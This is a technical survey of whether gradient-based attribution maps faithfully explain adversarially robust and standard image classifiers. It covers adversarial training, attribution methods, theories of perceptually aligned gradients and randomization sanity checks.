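# Faithfulness tests of attribution methods on adversarially robust and standard image classifiers

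## Attribution maps, robust training and what it means for a map to be faithful

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score that should show how much it mattered to a classifier's prediction. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image, and papers often call it a saliency map. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel. For a standard model, which is trained in the ordinary way on unmodified images, the input gradient tends to look like television static, perhaps a little denser around the object.

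Gradients look quite different for robust models, which are trained to keep their prediction when someone changes the input slightly in the worst possible way. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the model on such altered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the gradients of robust and standard models on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, while the standard models' gradients had no coherent pattern. The researchers only scaled and clipped the gradients for display, whereas earlier attempts to get recognisable patterns from a standard network's gradients had needed extra techniques. They called their experiments "only exploratory".

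Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues noted in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models still rested mostly on visualisations, and they asked for proper experiments with human subjects. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients are perceptually aligned, meaning they resemble what people see in the image, only in moderately robust models, and not in weakly or excessively robust ones. In data other than images, robust features often match nothing a person would recognise, and adversarial training can make explanations less accurate, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025).

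A gradient that looks like a dog is nice to have, but it may not describe the computation behind the label "dog" any better than a noisy gradient does. We need some definitions to ask precisely whether it does.

### Classifiers and adversarial training

A neural network classifier with weights $\theta$ takes an image $x$, a vector of pixel values, and computes one real number per class, called a logit. The logits are written $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{S_k} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Standard training picks the weights that minimise the average of a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct label $y$.

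Models trained this way are brittle. For nearly any image they classify correctly there is some change, too small for a person to notice, that flips the prediction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attacker into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

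The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. The budget $\epsilon$ caps the size of the perturbation. Under the most common measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it caps the change to each pixel value separately; under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the length of the whole perturbation vector. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the inner step by repeatedly moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulling the result back inside the budget. The direction of each step is the sign of the input gradient, so adversarial training works directly on the quantity that people later plot as an explanation.

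"Robust" means robust to some budget, and budgets vary widely. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, which is four steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used 0.1 on the same dataset, more than six times as much. Results for "robust models" in two papers may therefore come from rather different models.

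### The attribution methods

All the methods below produce a map for one image $x$ and one class $c$.

The input gradient is $\partial S_c(x) / \partial x$. Many researchers take its absolute value, and for colour images the largest value over the three channels. Some, such as Tsipras and colleagues, differentiate the loss instead of the logit. Choosing between the two seems to matter little for the comparison with robust models. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ran their tests both ways in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, and their results held.

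A derivative only describes how a function behaves right at $x$, which causes a problem known as saturation. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

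Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the real one:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output between baseline and input. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to this change.

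Gradient times input, $x \odot \partial S_c / \partial x$, multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. For a linear model, this gives each pixel's exact contribution to the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a side effect of the multiplication in deep networks. An edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there, and a pixel with value zero always gets zero attribution. Integrated gradients with a black baseline contains the same multiplication.

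SmoothGrad, the method from that paper, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is usually the input gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that more than 50 samples added little.

Guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass by discarding negative signals at each ReLU, as well as signals to units that were inactive in the forward pass. The maps are sharp, but they cannot show evidence against a class. GradCAM produces coarser maps by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k w_k A_k)$, where $A_k$ are the activation maps of the last convolutional layer and $w_k$ is the average derivative of the class score with respect to $A_k$. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang,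 Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews these gradient methods and many related ones.

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and measure how the class score changes, so they need no gradients. RISE masks the image at random many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. LIME cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and blanks random sets of them. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of LIME in which a patch's attribution is the mean class score over the masked copies where that patch stayed visible.

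### Faithful and plausible

An attribution map can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about systems that process text, but researchers on image models have since adopted its terms. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that the model never used.

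Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject human-provided labels of the "right" evidence, since these encode what the model ought to do. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be unfaithful.

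Bhusal and colleagues measured both properties for standard and robust models. They showed input-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which model each map came from. On a five-point scale, the students' agreement that a map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for standard models and 2.99 for robust ones. Their agreement that they trusted the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. To measure faithfulness, the team used ROAD, a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how fast accuracy falls. The ROAD score of input-gradient maps changed little, going from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and staying the same on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Integrated gradients improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33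 to 0.40 on ImageNette, with no gain on Fashion-MNIST.

The ImageNette figures deserve little weight, because the "robust" model there got only 12.2 per cent of images right under attack. The trust ratings are harder to dismiss. The students saw images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they trusted the robust model more than the standard one, even though it makes about twice as many errors on ordinary images from both datasets.

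A noisy map may still be faithful to the model. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that noisy maps might be "faithful descriptions of what the network is doing", because pixels scattered across the image may be central to the decision. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) goes further and argues that if a model relies on patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people, no explanation of the model can be both faithful and meaningful to them.

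### Three things a map can be faithful to

"What the prediction depends on" has at least three readings, and a map can be right under one and wrong under another. The saturating function can again serve as an example, this time with a score that depends on a single pixel, $S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$. Suppose that in every image of the dataset a second pixel $x_2$ has the same value as $x_1$, and that this value is 2 in one class and 0 in the other. Consider an image in which both pixels are 2.

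On one reading, a faithful map shows how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. Both pixels then get zero. The input gradient is correct by definition, for standard and robust models alike, so there would be nothing to test. But a map that is exact for one image may be a poor guide to a nearly identical one. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image imperceptibly and found that the partial derivatives of a single pixel swung sharply along the way.

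Another is the effect of removing an input. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score by 1, and setting $x_2$ to 0 changes nothing. This is probably closest to what most people mean by "the model used this pixel". But one cannot remove a pixel from an image, only replace it with, say, grey, black or a blur. Wang and colleagues point out that if the score then drops, it is hard to tell whether the lost information or the damage to the image caused the drop.

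On the last reading, a faithful map shows where in the image the information about the label lies. By that standard both pixels count fully, including the one the model doesn't use. Shah and colleagues use both this reading and a model-centred one without clearly separating them. In their abstract, the assumption under test is that large gradients highlight "discriminative task-relevant features". In the body of the paper, it is that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the model's prediction. Their main measure, DiffROAR, trains new models on either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels and compares their accuracy, so it measures label information. To draw conclusions about the original model, they rely on the observation that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. Their second test uses BlockMNIST, a dataset whose images have a digit in one half and a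 meaningless patch in the other, so the location of the label information is known in advance. If a model's score does react to small changes in the patch, a gradient that marks the patch correctly describes the model's local behaviour but not where the label information lies.

The tests in the following sections divide up like this:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Randomization tests | None of the three; only whether the map changes when one scrambles the model's weights or the training labels |
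| EvalAttAI (adds a scaled-down copy of the map to the image) | Response to small changes |
| Deletion, insertion, ROAD | Effect of removing or restoring pixels |
| ROAR and DiffROAR (mask pixels, then train a new model) | Where the label information lies, as far as a new model can use it |
| BlockMNIST and similar datasets | Where the label information lies, known by construction |
| Pointing game (does the top pixel fall in a human-drawn box?) | Plausibility; label information only if the box contains it |

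### Comparing maps from two different models

Judging faithfulness is harder when the maps come from different models. Faithfulness is a relation between a map and the model that produced it, so replacing a standard model with a robust one changes both.

A toy problem that Tsipras and colleagues built for another purpose illustrates this. Each input has one feature that agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, plus a large number $d$ of features that each correlate with it very weakly. A standard linear classifier can average the weak features and reach more than 99 per cent accuracy, but an attacker can shift them all at once with a small perturbation and push accuracy below 1 per cent. The robust classifier uses only the strong feature and stays at 95 per cent with or without the attack. The input gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, so the standard classifier's map has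 small, equal values on the $d$ weak features, while the robust classifier's map has a single large value on the strong one. The robust classifier's map is far easier to read, but both maps are perfectly faithful because each shows the weights its classifier uses.

Real pairs of models differ in more than the features they use. Nourelahi and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of five network architectures. Robust training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76 per cent to 56 per cent. They restricted the test to images that both models classified correctly, but on those images the standard ResNet-50 still had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the robust one. Any test that adds up class probabilities as it removes pixels will therefore start from a different value for each model, regardless of their attribution maps.

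Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests often rest on working assumptions, one of which is that a faithful method should explain two models the same way if they make the same decisions. A standard and a robust model often agree on a clean photograph, yet their gradients look nothing alike. The two models are different functions and stop agreeing once someone perturbs the photograph, so we should expect different maps, and the difference doesn't show that the gradient is unfaithful. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports a similar difference in systems that use CLIP, an image-and-text model, to help decode brain activity. Decoders built on robust versions of CLIP appear to rely on different parts of the image from decoders built on the original. However, the evidence for this is a set of attribution maps, so it already assumes that the maps are faithful.

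In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise a related complaint about tests of whether attributions stay stable under small input changes. They want a metric that reveals weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network. A partial remedy is to measure how much better each map scores than a random ranking of pixels on the same model, then compare that margin between the standard and robust models. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) normalise their deletion and insertion curves against a random ranking in *EvalAttAI*. They made their networks robust by training with random noise or using Bayesian models, without adversarial training. These networks produced more plausible maps but were not generally more explainable.

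The comparison is still worth making. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and propose asking how faithful a method is and for which models. Robust models could be a class for which the plain input gradient is faithful enough to be useful. A positive result would not show how much of that faithfulness is due to the gradient and how much to the model being easier to describe.

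## Why the gradients of robust models look cleaner

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the clean gradients of robust models. Adversarial training may make the gradients sparse, confine them to directions in which real images vary, turn them towards the nearest decision boundary, or make them resemble the image itself. All four can be true at once, but some give better reasons than others to expect a more faithful attribution map.

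### When the gradient ranks the inputs wrongly

A small made-up classifier shows how robust training could improve faithfulness. Its score is

$$f(x, z) = x + \sum_{i=1}^{1000} 0.01 \sin(1000\, z_i)$$

and it predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The input $x$ is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. The thousand inputs $z_i$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that carry no information about the class. The sine terms mostly cancel, with a sum that is typically around 0.2 in size, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs.

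The derivative of the score with respect to $x$ is 1. The derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $10\cos(1000 z_i)$, which has an average absolute value of about 6.4. Around 940 of the thousand $z_i$ get a larger gradient than $x$, so $x$, the only useful input, is hard to see in a gradient map. But setting one $z_i$ to zero changes the score by at most 0.01, while setting $x$ to zero changes it by 1. The sine terms have steep slopes but little effect on the score because they change direction after a very short distance.

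The noisy map is partly right, though. A sine term completes a full cycle every 0.0063, so each $z_i$ is within 0.0032 of a trough. An attacker who moves every $z_i$ to its nearest trough lowers the score by about 10. A drop of about 1 is enough to flip the prediction, and shifting every $z_i$ by 0.00016 in the worst direction would cause it. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel and move the score by about 0.04.

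Now suppose that training shrinks the factor 0.01 to 0.0001:

| | Factor 0.01 | Factor 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| Typical gradient for one $z_i$ | 6.4 | 0.064 |
| Number of $z_i$ ranked above $x$ | about 940 | 0 |
| Change in score from setting $x$ to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change from setting one $z_i$ to zero | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change from the worst joint perturbation of all $z_i$ | about 10 | about 0.1 |

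Ranking by gradient now puts $x$ first, as ranking by removal does. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes. Standard training does little to encourage this change because the sine terms hardly affect the loss on ordinary inputs, but adversarial training strongly encourages it.

Both gradients describe the effect of tiny changes exactly. Shrinking the sine terms makes the gradient a better guide to the effect of removing an input and to where the label information lies. Whether this happens in real networks depends on how much of a standard model's gradient comes from such steep but small oscillations. Smilkov and colleagues observed that derivatives change sharply between nearly identical images, which suggests that some of it does.

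### A penalty that favours sparse gradients

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out what a small attack adds to the loss. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so that pixel $i$ adds $\epsilon\,|\partial L / \partial x_i|$. Summing over the pixels gives

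$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values. Adversarial training with a small budget is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker does best by following the gradient itself, and the penalty becomes $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$.

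To see why the $\ell_1$ penalty favours sparse gradients, compare a gradient that has a single entry of 1 with a gradient that has a hundred entries of 0.1. Both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, so an $\ell_2$ attack does the same damage to each. Their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 10, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack does ten times as much damage to the model with the spread-out gradient. In the sine classifier, the $z_i$ contribute about 6,400 to the $\ell_1$ norm of the score's gradient and $x$ contributes 1, so nearly all the pressure falls on the sine terms. (The approximation breaks down for larger budgets. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ it predicts a change in score of about 64, but the sine terms can only lower the score by about 10.)

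For linear models the formula is exact. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) considers losses of the form $g(-y\, w \cdot x)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and $g$ is an increasing function. An $\ell_\infty$ attack turns this into $g(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y\, w \cdot x)$. The paper shows that, on average, a training step pushes a feature's weight towards zero if the feature is independent of the others given the label and its average agreement with the label is smaller than $\epsilon$. The push is stronger the further the agreement falls below $\epsilon$. This is why the robust classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem stops using its many weak features.

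Chalasani and colleagues also measured sparsity in deep networks, using the Gini index of integrated-gradients maps. The index is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly everything. Adversarial training raised it by 0.06 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10, while training with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights raised it by only 0.004, 0.008 and 0.022 respectively. On two tabular datasets, where the models were logistic regressions, the two methods did about equally well. One would expect this from the derivation, because the weights of a one-layer model determine its gradient directly, so penalising either has a similar effect. In a deep network, sparse weights don't guarantee a sparse gradient, whereas adversarial training acts on the gradient itself.

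The current theory extends beyond linear models to networks with one hidden layer. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied such networks with ReLU units and two classes. They proved that as the training set and the hidden layer grow, while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. If several classifiers achieve it, training favours the one with the smallest combination of average gradient $\ell_1$ norm and a measure of complexity. The proof is for a close variant of adversarial training, which coincides with the usual form only for certain losses, and it doesn't cover deep networks.

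In their experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets went with smaller $\ell_1$ norms and sparser gradients. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks, however, did not raise Hoyer sparsity, a measure unaffected by the gradient's overall size. Yet *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* reports aligned gradients in models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, so something besides sparsity must make those maps look good.

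Sparsity alone is also not evidence of faithfulness. The dense and sparse maps in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem were equally faithful. The sparse map of the modified sine classifier is more faithful only because the derivatives that disappeared came from wiggles that had almost no effect on the result of removing an input.

A gradient penalty may even make saturation worse. A model can satisfy the penalty most easily by keeping the score flat around most images and concentrating the change near the decision boundary. Lunk and colleagues expect this pattern, with a zero gradient at many data points and a sparse gradient at the rest.

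### Directions in which real images vary

Most arrays of pixel values look like static. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all arrays, called the data manifold. At each image, the tangent space of this surface contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay realistic, for example by thickening the stroke of a digit. Random pixel noise points almost entirely off the manifold.

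Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used this picture to explain why robust gradients look better. They trained a generative model on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, used it to reconstruct adversarial examples, and measured how far each example was from its reconstruction. Adversarial examples for robust models were closer to their reconstructions than those for standard models, and training against stronger attacks reduced the distance further. Since the perturbations follow the loss gradient, the gradients of the robust models must point in more realistic directions. They conjectured that standard training leaves the decision boundary tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt, but they checked this only on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

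Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, who wrote *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea precise. Let $P_x$ be the projection onto the tangent space at $x$, and $P_x^\perp$ the projection onto the directions perpendicular to it. A model $f$ is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if, for random noise $u$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + P_x^\perp u) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1$$

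and it has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

The first ratio compares the model's response to the unrealistic part of the noise with its response to all of the noise. The second ratio is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component.

They prove that the two conditions are equivalent, with $\rho_1 = \rho_2$, in the limit of vanishing Gaussian noise. For small noise, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ if each entry of $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Keeping only the component of the noise perpendicular to the manifold replaces $\nabla f(x)$ with $P_x^\perp \nabla f(x)$. The variance cancels in the ratio, which leaves the second definition.

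This holds for any differentiable model, so it doesn't explain why robust models should satisfy either condition. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, while the classification loss on the training images favours sensitivity only along the manifold. The model can therefore become less sensitive off the manifold without losing accuracy, but not along it. They support this argument with experiments but don't have a proof.

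A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still highlight features that are irrelevant to the label. In the sine classifier, the $z_i$ vary freely among real inputs, so they lie on the data manifold, but a good map should leave them out. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels, the distractor, independent of the label. They proved that the gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier, which computes the true class probabilities, lie on the manifold of signals. They hypothesize that people find a model's gradients aligned exactly when the gradients lie on this manifold. The division is useless for some datasets, because the whole image may count as signal if backgrounds are correlated with the class, as they often are when there are many classes.

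To test this explanation, the team trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to various levels of robustness, using a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing (which averages predictions over noisy copies of the image), or $\ell_2$ adversarial training. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder.

They also needed a reference for what a good gradient looks like. They took the score of a diffusion model, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which is the direction that makes the image a more probable example of its class. (This "score" has nothing to do with a classifier's class score.) A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and one can calculate the score from the difference between the denoised image and the original. To compare it with the classifier's gradient they used LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look by comparing the activations they produce in a separate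 neural network. All three training methods led through the same regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The models are accurate, but not yet less sensitive off the manifold than along it. Their gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it, and accuracy is still good. The gradients are most similar to the diffusion score in this range.
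- **Excessive robustness.** The models have also become insensitive to realistic changes. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients lose their similarity to the score.

The same decline appeared on a reduced-size version of ImageNet when the team trained excessively robust models.

The results of a comparison that uses only one robust model may therefore reflect that model's budget more than robustness in general. The CIFAR-10 model of Bhusal and colleagues may well be in the excessive regime, since its budget is large and its error rate roughly doubled.

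LPIPS similarity to a diffusion score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a classifier relied on a watermark, a faithful map would mark the watermark and would probably look nothing like the score. The theory behind the comparison does predict something about faithfulness if a model is close to Bayes optimal, namely that its gradients should fall on pixels that carry label information. Robust training made a model relatively less sensitive to noise on an irrelevant letter added to MNIST images, which gives this prediction some support.

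"Close to Bayes optimal" can only apply near real images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs of one class. More robust networks had smaller sets, but even the most robust of the 18 networks tested assigned high confidence to a vast range of images that no person would put in the class. The manifold account therefore gives little support to a map that depends on the model's behaviour far from the photograph, for example along a path from a black image.

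### The nearest decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, instead want an explanation to identify the features that put an input on one side of the decision boundary, the set of points where the prediction changes. A two-class linear classifier has a flat boundary, and its gradient is normal (perpendicular) to that boundary everywhere, so the shortest step that flips the prediction is along the gradient.

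A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of the input space, and its decision boundary consists of many flat pieces. If a piece of the boundary passes through the region that contains the image, the gradient is normal to that piece. Otherwise the gradient may be normal to the extension of another piece, where the network's prediction doesn't change.

Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the gradient is nevertheless a good approximation. Suppose that the gradient changes slowly around the image $x$, so that for every point $x'$ within a distance $\delta$

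$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x' - x\|$$

If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point, lies within that distance, and has the normal vector $n$, then

$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\|$$

The normal vector is the gradient at the boundary point, $n = \nabla f(x')$, so the second inequality is the first one applied to that point.

The argument depends on the assumption that $\lambda$ is small. Adversarial training aims to make predictions stable, which does not guarantee stable gradients. The two go together in simple cases. Chalasani and colleagues proved that for one-layer models, the loss plus a penalty for unstable integrated-gradients maps is exactly the adversarial loss. For deep networks the evidence is mixed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links the fragility of gradient maps to the curvature of the learned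 function and lists adversarial training among the earlier attempts to reduce it. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training usually makes maps more stable under input changes, but that the maps can still change noticeably under perturbations that don't change the prediction.

To find boundary points, Wang and colleagues ran several attack algorithms and kept the closest adversarial example. They then measured the $\ell_2$ distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary point. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this distance averaged 8.48 for the standard model and 0.41 for a model trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. Models trained with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 averaged 2.25 and 1.61. The gradient of the $\ell_2$-trained model changed much less than the standard model's even though the boundary was farther from the image, at an average distance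 of 2.62 compared with 0.55.

However, the measure is a raw distance, with no stated correction for gradient length. Robust training shrinks gradients, and two short vectors are close together whatever their directions. In the sine classifier, the distance falls even though the directions agree less. The original gradient has a length of about 224 and its distance from the boundary normal is about 22, so the two vectors are only about 6 degrees apart. After the sine terms shrink, the distance is about 2.2, but the gradient is only about 2.4 long and the angle is roughly 60 degrees. Angles would have been more informative for the ImageNet models too.

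A smaller problem is that the search found an adversarial example for only 72 per cent of images on the standard ImageNet model. When it failed, it returned the last point it had reached, which may not be near a boundary. Another is that, with more than two classes, the normal vector is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, but Wang and colleagues use the gradient of a single class score.

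They also used the idea to develop two attribution methods that work on standard models. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) uses that point, instead of a black image, as the baseline for integrated gradients. On a standard ResNet-50, BIG gave sharper maps than ordinary integrated gradients, so a clean map doesn't require a robust model. The team evaluated the maps against human-drawn boxes around the objects, which can't be used to tell whether the maps are more faithful.

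The boundary account also predicts that a gradient close to the boundary normal correctly shows which small change would flip the model's decision. This doesn't extend to removing pixels, which is a much larger change. On the standard ImageNet model, the nearest boundary is about 0.55 away, while turning a single white pixel black moves the image by about 1.7. Similarly, the sine classifier's original gradient nearly matches the boundary normal but still ranks $x$ below about 940 useless inputs.

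In some networks, following the gradient moves an image across the decision boundary by changing it in a realistic way. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes classifiers whose output can never change by more than the distance the input moves, trained with a loss from optimal transport theory. Their gradients point towards the closest real example of another class, and following the gradient can turn a handwritten 0 into a 5.

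### Resemblance between the gradient and the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed that robust gradients look meaningful because they resemble the image. They defined the alignment of an image $x$ with the gradient of its predicted class score $S_c$ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla S_c(x) \rangle|}{\|\nabla S_c(x)\|}$$

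which is the length of the image's component along the gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes and the score $w \cdot x$, the alignment is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$. This is also the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. For images of a given length, a linear classifier can only be more robust if its weight vector looks more like the image, or like its negative.

ReLU networks add a complication. Their class scores split exactly into two parts,

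$$S_c(x) = \langle x, \nabla S_c(x) \rangle + \beta_c(x)$$

where $\beta_c$ collects the contributions of the bias terms. Etmann and colleagues applied this to the difference between the predicted class score and that of its closest rival. They showed that the estimated distance to the boundary is at most the alignment plus a term that grows with the biases. A network without biases has no extra term, and the distance equals the alignment. Otherwise, a robust network needs either a well-aligned gradient or a large bias contribution.

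They tested this on networks made robust with a gradient penalty, without adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both MNIST and ImageNet, although it levelled off among the most robust MNIST networks. Among individual images, those further from the boundary had better-aligned gradients on MNIST, but there was no visible relation on ImageNet. The median could still rise on ImageNet because $\langle x, \nabla S_c \rangle / \|\nabla S_c\|$ was centred near zero and spread out as the networks became more robust. Alignment therefore can't explain why the map of a particular photograph looks good.

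High alignment isn't a sign of faithfulness either, because a map that just copied the image would get the highest possible alignment for any model. Kim and colleagues point to this danger in guided backpropagation, whose sharp maps partly reconstruct the image and have little to do with the decision. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A black pixel adds nothing to the inner product, even if the absence of ink there distinguishes one digit from another, and shifting or rescaling the colours changes the measure.

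Their decomposition does matter for the faithfulness of gradient times input, whose pixel scores add up to $\langle x, \nabla S_c(x) \rangle$ and so account for the whole class score only if the bias part is small. On ImageNet, the median size of the gradient part rose from about 40 per cent of the median score difference to nearly 100 per cent as the networks became more robust. Gradient times input thus came closer to explaining the full margin between the top two classes, though a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct share for each pixel. On MNIST, the gradient part started near 100 per cent and fell below half in the most robust networks, so gradient times input explained less of the decision as robustness increased.

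## Randomization tests: does the map depend on the model?

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It needs no classifier or training data, yet its output can look a lot like an attribution map, since the object in a photograph usually has strong outlines. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to catch attribution methods that behave like edge detectors. Both compare the maps of a trained network with those of a network with the same architecture that could not have learned the task. If the maps look the same, they can't describe anything the trained network learned.

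### The two tests

Weight randomization starts with a map from the trained network. In the cascading version, the experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer, which outputs the logits, with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same image. The experimenter then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until the whole network is random. In the layer-by-layer version, only one layer is random at a time and the others keep their trained weights, which helps show which layers a map depends on. Adebayo's team ran both versions on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 blocks, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

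For label randomization, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network until it predicts the shuffled labels of more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. The experimenter then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

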